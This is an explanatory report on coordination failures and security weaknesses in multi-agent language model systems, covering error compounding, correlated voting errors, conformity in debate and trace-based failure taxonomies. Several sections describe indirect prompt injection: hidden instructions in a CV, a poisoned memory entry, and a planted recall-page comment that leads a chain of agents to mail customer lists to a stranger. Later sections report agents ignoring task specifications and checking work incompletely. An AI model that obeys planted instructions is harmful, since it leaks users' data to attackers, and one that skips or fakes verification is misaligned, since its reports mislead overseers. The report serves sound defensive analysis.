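# Coordination failures and security weaknesses in multi-agent language model systems

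## What are multi-agent language model systems, and what can go wrong in them?

A multi-agent language model system is a group of two or more AI agents that work on a task together, exchanging messages or sharing memory, files or tools. Each agent runs on a language model, a program trained to continue text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers build these systems to write software, search the web, analyse company accounts and handle routine office work. Some of their failures also happen in human organisations, such as two workers doing the same job or leaving out a detail when they pass on a message. Others come from the way language models process text, and these can let outsiders attack the system.

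### From a model to an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. If a user wants a meeting set up, the model lists the steps and the user has to carry them out. The user becomes the model's hands, as Granados (2026) puts it in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a search or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires an agent to keep its state from one turn to the next and to plan towards a goal.

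Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out formally. The agent has a history *h*, which starts with the description of the task. At step *t* the model reads the history and picks an action *a*. The surrounding software carries the action out, gets back a result *o*, and adds both to the end:

*h*(*t*+1) = *h*(*t*) + (*a*, *o*)

When the history grows longer than the model can take in at once, the software cuts some of it off. A single history holds the user's instructions, database results and text from web pages. This mixing matters a good deal when an attacker has written one of those pages.

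Under this definition, an agent that drafts an answer, criticises the draft and revises it is still one agent, because it does all three in a single loop. A second agent would run in a separate loop with its own history.

### Why developers use several agents

A small firm might run three agents, one to read web pages, one to query customer records, and one to send email. A single agent with all three tools could do the same work, so why would the firm use three?

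The obvious reason to use several agents is speed, since web agents can read different sites at the same time while a single agent would read them in turn. Each agent can also have a specialised role, with short instructions and only the tools for its job, so the web agent can't open the customer records. The agents keep separate histories, so if the web agent reads forty pages to find one fact and passes on only that fact, the email agent's history stays short. A second agent can also check the first one's work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adds robustness as a benefit, since one agent may succeed where another fails.

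The drawback is that each agent has less information. A single agent has everything it has seen in one place, but agents in a group have to condense their information into messages, which loses detail. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". The email agent doesn't have to read those forty pages, so it misses the fact that page thirty-eight contradicted the rest.

Information can move from one agent to another by several routes. The most common is messages, which are usually written in ordinary prose. Agents can also share files. For example, the records agent might export a spreadsheet that the email agent opens. Some systems have a shared memory that several agents read from and write to, and text can stay there for a long time before it affects an agent. Chu describes a poisoned document, picked up in a routine web search, that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes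 its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. Tool results are the least obvious route. When the records agent looks up a customer, the database may return a note that another agent wrote last month, and the result may not show where the note came from.

### Who can send messages to whom

A multi-agent system's topology is the pattern of links between its agents. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies.

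| Topology | Who can send to whom | How the results come together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each worker sends its output to an aggregator, and workers never hear from each other | The aggregator joins the outputs end to end |
| Centralised (a star) | An orchestrator exchanges messages with each sub-agent | The orchestrator combines the outputs and can check or overrule them |
| Decentralised (all-to-all) | Every agent can write to every other | The agents debate in rounds and settle on a consensus |
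| Hybrid | A star, plus some direct links between sub-agents | The orchestrator combines the outputs after some sub-agents have conferred |

The orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents (its sub-agents) and combines their results. If the three office agents form a star, a manager's request goes to an orchestrator, which asks the web agent for a fact and the records agent for a list, then gives both to the email agent. In an all-to-all arrangement, the three would write to each other directly and decide among themselves who does what. An independent arrangement makes little sense for them, because the email agent needs what the others find, but it suits a job like sending five copies of the web agent to five different sites. The office could also run as a chain, where each agent hands its work to the next, which is a simple and natural design for this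 kind of job but isn't among the four in the table.

In Kim and colleagues' version of the independent topology, the aggregator doesn't compare the agents' outputs, take a vote or throw anything out. They left these steps out to isolate the effect of working in parallel. A developer could easily add a vote to a real system, so Kim and colleagues' results for independent agents shouldn't be read as results for groups that vote.

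They also distinguish communication (passing messages) from coordination (deciding who does what and when). In a star, the orchestrator coordinates and the messages mostly carry findings. In an all-to-all group, both happen in the same conversation, so an agent reading a message has to work out whether it contains a finding, an opinion about the plan, or a request.

### Two protocols

Two open standards now cover much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an AI application connects to tools and data. A program called a server offers tools that the model can run, documents it can read, and ready-made prompts. In the office, the records agent would reach the customer database through an MCP server, which gives it a written description of each query it can make. The model reads these descriptions too, but the MCP specification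 treats them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The specification also requires an application to get the user's consent before it runs any tool. The protocol cannot enforce either rule, so both depend on whoever builds the application.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), reduces the protocol to four objects. An agent card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identity and a state, such as "working" or "completed". A message carries text, files, links or structured data, and an artifact is the output of a task. Version 1.0 of the protocol came out in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation.

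A2A's designers assumed that the agent on the other end is opaque. If the firm hires another company's agent to do its web reading, the firm's own agents can see the card, the state of the task and the finished summary, but not which model wrote the summary, what tools it used or what plan it followed. The design is sensible for companies that don't want to show each other their internal workings, but it also means that "completed" is the other agent's own report, and the firm would need another way to check the summary.

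### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The term dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job description. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that text as an instruction instead of as part of the CV it is scoring. Security people call this *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote a document that the model reads. In a direct attack, the attacker types the instructions into the system.

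A similar problem occurs in SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. The proper fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine never interprets the text as a command, whatever it contains.

David C argues that language models have no equivalent, and the loop described earlier shows why. Everything the agent has received sits in one history, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it, without processing instructions and data separately. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user's instructions, mark untrusted passages, or run a detector over incoming text. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but none creates the hard boundary that a database has. He concludes that prompt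 injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is, though this is a judgement about current models and not a proven result. He advises treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider may always be able to trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

The problem is harder to solve in a group of agents. A lone agent that reads web pages could in principle follow a simple rule of taking orders only from the user. Agents in a group can't follow that rule, because they divide the work by taking requests from one another. For example, a message asking the email agent to write to somebody is the kind of text that agent is designed to act on.

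### The same handoff can carry an accident or an attack

Suppose the firm sells toasters, and the manufacturer posts a recall notice on its website for toasters made between March and June. The firm's manager asks the agents to warn the affected customers. The agents work in a chain. The web agent summarises the notice for the records agent, which finds the customers and passes the list to the email agent.

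In the accidental version, the web agent leaves the end date out of its summary, so the recall appears to cover every toaster made since March. The records agent finds everyone who bought one, the email agent writes to all of them, and many people throw away toasters that were never recalled. The records and email agents did their jobs correctly given the information they had.

Now suppose the recall page has a comment section, where a stranger has posted instructions for shops to send their lists of affected customers to an outside address. The comment is worded like part of the recall procedure, so the web agent mistakes it for part of the notice and includes it in its summary. The records agent compiles the list, and the email agent sends it to the stranger, who never accessed the firm's systems.

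In both cases the problem spreads when the web agent sends the records agent a few lines of ordinary prose, and the format of the message doesn't show which kind of problem it contains. The theft also needed the whole group, because the web agent can't open the customer records, the records agent can't send email, and the email agent never saw the page. Chu considers this typical of attacks on agents, in which the harm comes from a combination of actions that the agent had permission to take individually.

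Accidents are easier to measure than attacks. A developer who runs the recall task a thousand times on ordinary notices will have a fair idea of how often the summary goes wrong. Attacks in general have no such rate, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings to find one that works. David C makes this point about filters that block known phrases, since there are endless ways to rephrase an instruction. A low error rate on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of safety against attacks, and an attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach their goal) applies only to the attacks that somebody tried.

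Attackers may also take control of one of the agents, which is then called a compromised agent. Chu describes how a single compromised sub-agent in a company's system can spread malicious instructions because the other agents trust it, until the entire network is affected. Chu lists this under "production incidents" but describes it as something that can happen and gives no date or company, so it is better read as a possible attack than as a documented one.

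### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues, whose report for the Cooperative AI Foundation has become a common starting point, instead sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anybody wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. Researchers demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one copy on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Both copies aimed to clear a path for the ambulance, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes. Copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. The experiment shows that two agents can fail together even when each follows a good rule, but its set-up makes a clash very likely, so the failure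 rate is not an estimate of how often real agents miscoordinate.

*Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Hammond and colleagues cite a benchmark called GovSim, in which models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of cases. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when competing sellers keep prices high. The report's real-world example is German petrol stations, where profit margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28% after stations adopted pricing algorithms, though these were not language models.

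Attack isn't one of the three types. Hammond and colleagues treat failures that come from incompetence or vulnerability separately, as risk factors, so the planted comment would count as a security problem and the dropped end date as an error that spread through a network. The dropped end date could also count as miscoordination, which they define as agents with the same goal falling short of the best they could have done, because the toaster mailing certainly fell short of that.

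The office agents have one owner and one goal, which Hammond and colleagues think is the most likely way for common-interest groups to arise. Conflict and collusion matter less in such a system, so the rest of this report focuses mainly on miscoordination and attack. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and predicting each other, but warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable. I also expect better models to drop fewer end dates, but a chain of agents works only if every handoff goes right, and a small chance of error at each one can still add up.

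## How do errors compound when several agents share a task?

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it gets ten steps in a row right only about 60% of the time. Developers often cite this calculation as a warning about long chains of agents, but its assumptions don't always hold. The calculation is different when agents vote on one answer, where the result depends mostly on whether they make the same mistakes.

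### Chains

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the other steps turn out, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance that every step succeeds is 90% for two steps, 77% for five and 60% for ten. More reliable agents slow this decline but don't eliminate it. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Six Sigma Agent* that a 99% success rate per step gives a 90.4% success rate over ten steps but only 36.6% over a hundred.

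If a checker after every step catches 80% of the errors and the agent fixes those, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and a ten-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

That figure holds only if the checker never rejects good work. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, and the agent replaces each with a wrong one. The error rate per step is then 5.75%, and the chain succeeds 55% of the time, which is worse than having no checker. If the agent instead redoes all rejected work with its usual 95% accuracy, the chain succeeds about 87% of the time. A developer who knows only the share of errors that a checker catches can't tell which of these will happen.

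### Parallel parts

The toaster firm could send five copies of its web agent to five different sites and join their findings into one report, which is right only if all five findings are right. Here it is easier to count errors, so from now on *p* is the chance that an agent gets its part *wrong*. One agent is right with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, if their errors are independent, so the report contains at least one error with probability

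1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five agents each have a 5% error rate and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them errs is 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%. This is one minus the probability that every agent in a chain of five is correct.

The chance of at least one error can never exceed *n* × *p*, which is 25% here, even if the agents' errors are not independent. Adding up the five separate chances counts a report with two errors twice, so the total can be too high but never too low.

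Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, builds a theorem on this calculation. He defines error amplification as the chance that the combined result is wrong, divided by the chance that one agent gets its part wrong. For *n* independent agents, the amplification is at most *n*. If a central agent reviews the parts and catches a share *d* of the errors, it is at most *n* × (1 − *d*). Banu assumes that errors in different parts are independent, that one surviving error spoils the result, and that the reviewer catches errors at the same rate in every part. In his example, three coding agents each have a 10% error rate, so their combined work fails 27.1% of the time, an amplification of 2.71. A reviewer that catches half the errors lowers the failure rate to 14.3% and the amplification to 1.43. Kim, Gu and colleagues measured a 17.2-fold amplification in real tests of independent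 agents, but Banu warns that their ratio averages over many kinds of task and can't be put into his formula.

In this model, dividing the work adds no errors. A single agent that visited all five sites, with a 5% error rate at each, would also produce a faulty report 22.6% of the time. Banu's amplification of nearly three doesn't mean that three agents do worse than one agent would on the whole job, because Banu divides by one agent's error rate on one part. Any errors that come from dividing the work must be due to something the model leaves out, such as the detail that agents lose when they condense their findings into messages.

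If the five web agents tend to fail on the same days, the firm gets fewer faulty reports, because the same number of errors is spread over fewer reports. When agents vote on an answer, shared errors increase the number of faulty reports.

### Voting

Suppose three agents answer the same yes-or-no question, each is wrong 20% of the time, and the group takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The group is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as one agent.

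Now suppose that on half the questions all three share one draw, as if they had copied from the same source. On those questions they are jointly wrong 20% of the time, and on the rest 10.4%, which averages to 15.2%. Adding voters then helps much less:

| Number of voters, each wrong 20% of the time | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, one shared draw on half the questions |
|---|---|---|
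| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 11.0% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 10% |

The last column can't fall below 10%, because on half the questions the group effectively has one voter. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as the group grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the share of cases in which a shared factor makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared factor makes some questions harder but still leaves the voters better than a coin toss on all of them, a large enough group still gets the right answer, but it needs more voters to do so.

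Researchers often express dependence as an effective number of voters. If γ is the correlation between two voters' errors (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always err together), then *n* voters are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ)

independent ones. However large the group, this never exceeds 1/γ. In the last column of the table γ is 0.5, so no group is worth more than two independent voters, and with a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten. The formula describes how steady the share of wrong votes is, so it gives a rough idea of accuracy and not a forecast.

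Voting tolerates more errors when a question has many possible answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that wrong derivations in open-ended reasoning can lead to many different answers. The correct answer can then win with less than half the votes, even if the agents' errors are substantially correlated. Errors harm the vote mainly when several agents give the same wrong answer.

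### Shared models and training data

Agents that run on the same model have the same knowledge gaps and tend to do poorly on the same questions. The usual remedy is to mix models from different companies, in the hope that their errors will differ.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with 13% and 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even across companies, so better models may make fewer errors, but a larger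 share of those errors may overlap.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent voters of the same quality predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those items they all gave the same wrong answer, so a developer who trusted unanimous votes would have accepted all 29 wrong answers.

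Ambiguity in the items explains little of Kohli's result. Some items are ambiguous, and a model that disagrees with most annotators isn't always mistaken, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 voters on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Using one model per family didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation. The panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

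*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found the same pattern on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed many questions that some model had answered correctly. Voting may still beat picking a model at random when a developer has no answer key to find out which is best.

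None of these studies isolates shared training data as the cause. A plausible wrong option could also mislead models trained on quite different texts. The outcome of the vote is much the same under either explanation.

### Conformity during discussion

Agents that start with different errors can end up sharing them if they talk before giving their final answers. In a multi-agent debate, each agent answers a question, reads the others' answers and may revise its own, usually over several rounds. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments on human conformity, people repeated a plainly wrong answer on about 32% of trials after everyone else in the room had given it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts these experiments for language models.

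Conformity can correct an agent's error when the majority is right, but it can spread errors when the majority is wrong. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured both effects in standard debates between agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Across four sets of questions, agents in a wrong minority adopted the correct majority answer 65% to 79% of the time, while agents in a correct minority adopted the wrong majority answer 23% to 51% of the time. The agents were more likely to switch when the majority was right, but on the hardest mathematics questions, correct dissenters still gave in about half the time.

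Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks with groups of open models and, on six of their eight datasets, compared the first-round majority with the final answer. A minority started with the correct answer but failed to change the group's in 13.5% of debates, and the correct minority prevailed in 5.8%. Correct minorities did worst on ethics questions, where they failed in 28.8% of debates and prevailed in 1.9%.

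A plain vote after the first round would have overruled every one of those minorities, so these figures don't show that debate does worse than voting. The first-round majority was wrong in about 61% of debates, and the group corrected it in about a third of those cases. The group switched from a correct majority answer to a wrong one in only 3.6% of all debates. Overall, the groups were right more often after debate than a first-round vote would have been, but less often on ethics questions.

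Discussion may not have caused that gain. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering independently once both used the same method to pick the final answer. In the study by Pitre and colleagues, new evidence seems to have helped more than adding more agents. Giving some groups a retrieval tool cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

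*Silent Dissent* (2026) tested whether agents that give in to a majority still represent the premise behind their original answer. Researchers had agents answer alone and then face a unanimous majority, and examined the models' internal activations. In all four models tested, agents that gave in still represented the original premise. How often they gave in depended heavily on the set-up. One small model gave in 8% of the time when it could see its own earlier answer, and 89% of the time when the researchers hid it. Software that trims an agent's history to save space could accidentally have the same effect, and an attacker who controls one of the agents could exploit the others' tendency to conform.

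### Repair, uneven steps and harmless errors

Later agents sometimes fix errors they inherit, which the chain calculation leaves out. In the toaster recall, the records agent might see that the notice has no end date and ask the web agent to look again. Suppose each step introduces an error 5% of the time, and each later agent has a 50% chance of repairing a faulty result it receives. After ten steps, the result is right about 91% of the time, compared with 60% without repair. After a hundred steps, it is still right about 91% of the time, compared with less than 1% without repair. If the chance of repair is only 10%, the success rate levels off at about 67%.

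Pitre and colleagues had a language model annotate 500 successful debates without telling it the outcome, and it found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. A misreading of the question that persisted across rounds was much more common in failed debates, appearing in 60% of them compared with 8% of successful ones. Debating agents all see the same question, but an agent in a chain may see only a summary. The email agent can't tell that an end date is missing if it has never seen the notice, and nobody can change an email after it has been sent.

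Steps and jobs also vary in difficulty, which can raise or lower the overall success rate. If all ten steps in a chain succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 60% of the time. If nine steps succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 59% of the time, the average is still 95%, but the chain succeeds only 54% of the time. The average is also 95% if every step succeeds in half the jobs and each step has a 90% success rate in the other half, but then 67% of jobs succeed. An average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often a chain succeeds. It also doesn't show where a checker would help most. In the chain with one weak step, raising that step's success rate from 59% to 90% would raise the chain's from 54% to 82%.

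Many errors do no harm. If the web agent misspells the manufacturer's name in its summary, the right customers still get the right email. If half of all errors are harmless, the ten-step chain succeeds 78% of the time. But one error can make another more likely. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, groups that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as groups at the same stage that hadn't, though the early agreement may not have been the cause.

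### The Six Sigma Agent

The chain calculation is too pessimistic because some errors are repaired or harmless. Patel and colleagues, at the company Lyzr, are too optimistic about voting. They named their system after Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that allows at most 3.4 defects per million. It splits a job into small actions and has several agents carry out each one, using cheap models from different companies. Software then groups answers that mean the same thing and selects the answer with the most votes. They report that voting reduces a 5% error rate to 0.11% with five agents and to 3.4 errors per million with up to thirteen, a 14,700-fold improvement on a single agent. They present these figures as the results of tests on invoices, support tickets and contracts.

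The paper's numbers come from the voting formula for independent errors, as its appendix shows. The paper gives no count of test actions, and showing a rate of 3.4 per million by testing would take roughly 880,000 actions in a row without an error. With thirteen independent agents that each have a 5% error rate, the formula gives about one wrong majority per million actions, not 3.4, which is the threshold of the standard. The system also starts with only five votes per action and, by default, accepts any answer that gets three of them, so three matching wrong answers would pass before the other eight agents had voted.

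Patel and colleagues model correlated errors with a formula that works like the shared draw in the table above. If the correlation is ρ, the group behaves like a single agent with probability ρ and like independent voters the rest of the time. They report a correlation of 0.08 for models from different companies, which in their formula gives an error rate of 0.08 × 5% = 0.4%, or about 4,000 errors per million. This is more than a thousand times the rate they claim. They conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but this comes from an algebra error, and the correct limit for thirteen agents is about 0.00005. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39 on a different kind of task, which would give an error rate of about 2%.

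Even 4,000 errors per million would be one-twelfth of a single agent's error rate, and parts of the design are sensible. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share. In one of their examples, a split vote on a security report led a human to review the report, which is a good use of disagreement. Kohli's panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% of the time when it wasn't.

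The error rate matters most in long jobs. Patel and colleagues claim that 3.4 errors per million would allow about 29,400 actions in a row with 99.99% reliability, but their formula gives only 29. At 4,000 errors per million, a job that needs 100 correct actions in a row would succeed about 67% of the time.

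## Which coordination failures do researchers find when they read the logs?

An error rate shows how often a system fails, but to find out what went wrong, somebody has to read the trace, the full log of a run with every message, tool call and result in order. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read 150 traces and sorted the failures they found into 14 kinds, a list that many later papers use. Their more disputable conclusion is that better models won't be enough to fix these systems, because much of the fault lies in how developers organise the agents.

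### The fourteen failure modes

The annotators used grounded theory, a social science method. They described whatever went wrong in each trace without starting from a list of failures, compared their descriptions and merged the ones that overlapped. Three of them then labelled 15 traces separately and revised the definitions where they disagreed.

Their agreement came to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for lucky matches. If *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

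κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The correction for chance matters because most traces lack most of the failures, so two people who marked almost no failures would usually agree. If chance produced 80% agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean the annotators agreed 97.6% of the time. The score is high, but the annotators had worked out the definitions together, and outsiders might agree less. Agreement that a failure occurred also doesn't show that it caused the run to fail.

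Reading traces by hand is slow, so the researchers gave the definitions to a language model and had it label many more. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.77. The dataset behind *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* now holds more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks, ready-made multi-agent systems that developers can download and adapt. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, and newer models have since replaced all of them.

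The percentages below, from the latest version of the paper, are shares of all failures found, not of runs, because one run can contain several failures.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
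| | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent forgets recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (32.35%) | Conversation reset | The discussion restarts and loses its progress | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or missing information | 6.8% |
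| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from its goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something that another needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The agents stop before the work is complete | 6.2% |
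| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | An agent checks the result and gets the check wrong | 9.1% |

Each label describes what an agent did, even though the group names suggest causes. For example, a repeated step counts under "system design" whether the developer wrote bad instructions or the model failed to follow good ones.

### Three failed runs

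ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, imitates a software company. Its agents play executives, programmers and reviewers, who discuss a request and then write the program. Cemri and colleagues asked it for a version of Wordle, the word-guessing game, with a new five-letter word each day. The agents wrote a game that drew on a fixed list of words. When the researchers explicitly ruled out a fixed list, the agents used one again and added new errors. Since the clearer request didn't help, Cemri and colleagues blame the way ChatDev turns requests into work, but a model that was bad at following instructions could have produced similar logs.

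The second run, an example of inter-agent misalignment, involved a supervisor agent and a sub-agent that operated a phone app. The supervisor gave the phone agent a login that used an email address as the username. The phone agent had documentation showing that the app required a phone number, but it never passed this on to the supervisor, and the supervisor never asked why the login had failed. Either message could have prevented the failure. The agents kept trying until the supervisor gave up on the task.

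In the third run, ChatDev's agents wrote a chess program. The reviewing agent checked that the code compiled, but no agent tested the program against the rules of chess, so it passed review with bugs that would only appear during a game. This is a failure of verification, although the programmer agent made the original mistake. A system with a reviewer can therefore still fail this way if the reviewer checks the wrong thing.

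Cemri and colleagues also found these failures in runs that succeeded. A developer who finds a repeated step in a failed run can't assume the repetition caused the failure, because agents may repeat steps just as often in runs that succeed.

### Changing roles and workflows

To test whether organisation matters, Cemri and colleagues changed two systems while keeping the models the same. In ChatDev, a junior executive agent had been closing discussions before the agents had covered all the user's requirements. In one change, the researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion, and told the reviewer to check unusual cases. ChatDev also normally goes through its phases once, in order. In a second change, they had the system send the work back for further rounds until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the code had passed its reviews,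 or until the system reached a limit on rounds.

The original ChatDev solved 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%). It solved 11 (34.4%) with the new role descriptions and 13 (40.6%) with the new workflow. Chance could explain a difference of five tasks in a sample this small, and even the best version failed on 19.

The other system, AG2, solved mathematical word problems. With GPT-4, rewriting the prompt to include a check of the answer raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while a new workflow with separate agents for solving, writing code and verifying raised it only to 85.5%. With GPT-4o, both changes raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%.

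### The collaboration tax

A long trace from a software project contains hard problems as well as awkward handoffs, so it is difficult to tell how much damage the handoffs did. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, avoided this difficulty by using 32 tasks that a single model can usually solve. They split the information for each task between two copies of the same model, so that neither could find the answer without the other, and let them exchange messages. The tax is the score that the pair loses:

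tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two agents with part of it each

If one agent scored 0.90 and the pair scored 0.45, the tax would be 0.45, or half of the solo score.

Sun and colleagues used three kinds of task. In spatial tasks, such as finding a path, the agents had to agree on where the coordinates started and which way they ran. In relational tasks they had to match names and categories, and in constraint puzzles they had to line up numbering and order. The researchers ran each task 50 times per model in each arrangement. The solo agent could revise its answer once, to offset the extra passes a pair gets through conversation. Pairs that reached the limit of 50 exchanges without finishing got credit for the best answer either agent had proposed.

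In a test of 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs. The loss shrank steadily as the models became more capable, but even the strongest lost some. Every model lost the most on spatial tasks and the least on constraint puzzles.

Sun and colleagues then used a language model to look for four habits in each conversation:

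- *Grounding* means that every claim comes from information that one of the agents has. A pair fails here when an agent makes up a fact.
- *Querying* means that at least one agent asks its partner for a specific fact.
- *Integration* means that an agent puts the facts from both sides together in one message before the pair settles on an answer.
- *Re-derivation* means that the agent receiving a proposed answer works it out again before accepting it.

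In the toaster recall, a records agent that guessed a missing end date would fail at grounding. If it detected that the date was missing but continued without requesting it from the web agent, it would fail at querying.

Successful pairs did all four more often than failed pairs. Grounding was close to a requirement, since pairs that invented a value didn't recover. Integration predicted the size of the loss best. Re-derivation predicted it almost as well but added very little once integration was known, perhaps because an agent can't easily recompute an answer if nobody has put the facts together. A regression on features of the conversation accounted for about 48% of the variation in the loss on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

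Sun and colleagues added four clauses to the agents' instructions, one for each habit. They report that this closed "a substantial fraction" of the gap but not all of it. When they removed the clauses one at a time, they found that the most important one depended on the kind of task. They infer that the failures come from conversation, not reasoning, because a few lines of prompt couldn't so easily repair a lack of ability. This inference is too quick, since a short instruction to work step by step can also improve a single model's reasoning. The experiment does show that the models could recover some of the lost score with better instructions.

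Developers of real systems could often avoid the tax by giving all the information to one agent, so it doesn't apply to all teams. It applies most directly when they can't, for example when customer records must stay with one agent for privacy.

### Errors that debating groups fail to correct

Agents in a debate all see the same question, so they have less information to share than Sun and colleagues' pairs, but they can still persuade each other to accept wrong answers. Pitre and colleagues built a taxonomy of these errors from 3,211 failed debates. Language models summarised each debate and sorted the errors into six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools or evidence. One debate can have errors in several categories.

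Three people also annotated 200 of the failed debates, at first without seeing the taxonomy. About 93% of the errors they described matched one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. Compared with the human labels, the automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

The headline result is that 94.9% of the failed debates contained a failure to recover from an error. This sounds more informative than it is, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has nearly always failed to correct something. The comparison with the 500 successful debates described earlier is more useful:

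| Kind of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Premature consensus (one type of consensus error) | 20% | 71% |

Failed debates were much more likely than successful ones to contain premature agreements and corrections that no agent took up. The measured gap may be somewhat too large, because the labels for the failed debates came from summaries of what had gone wrong, while the model that annotated the successful debates wasn't told how they had ended.

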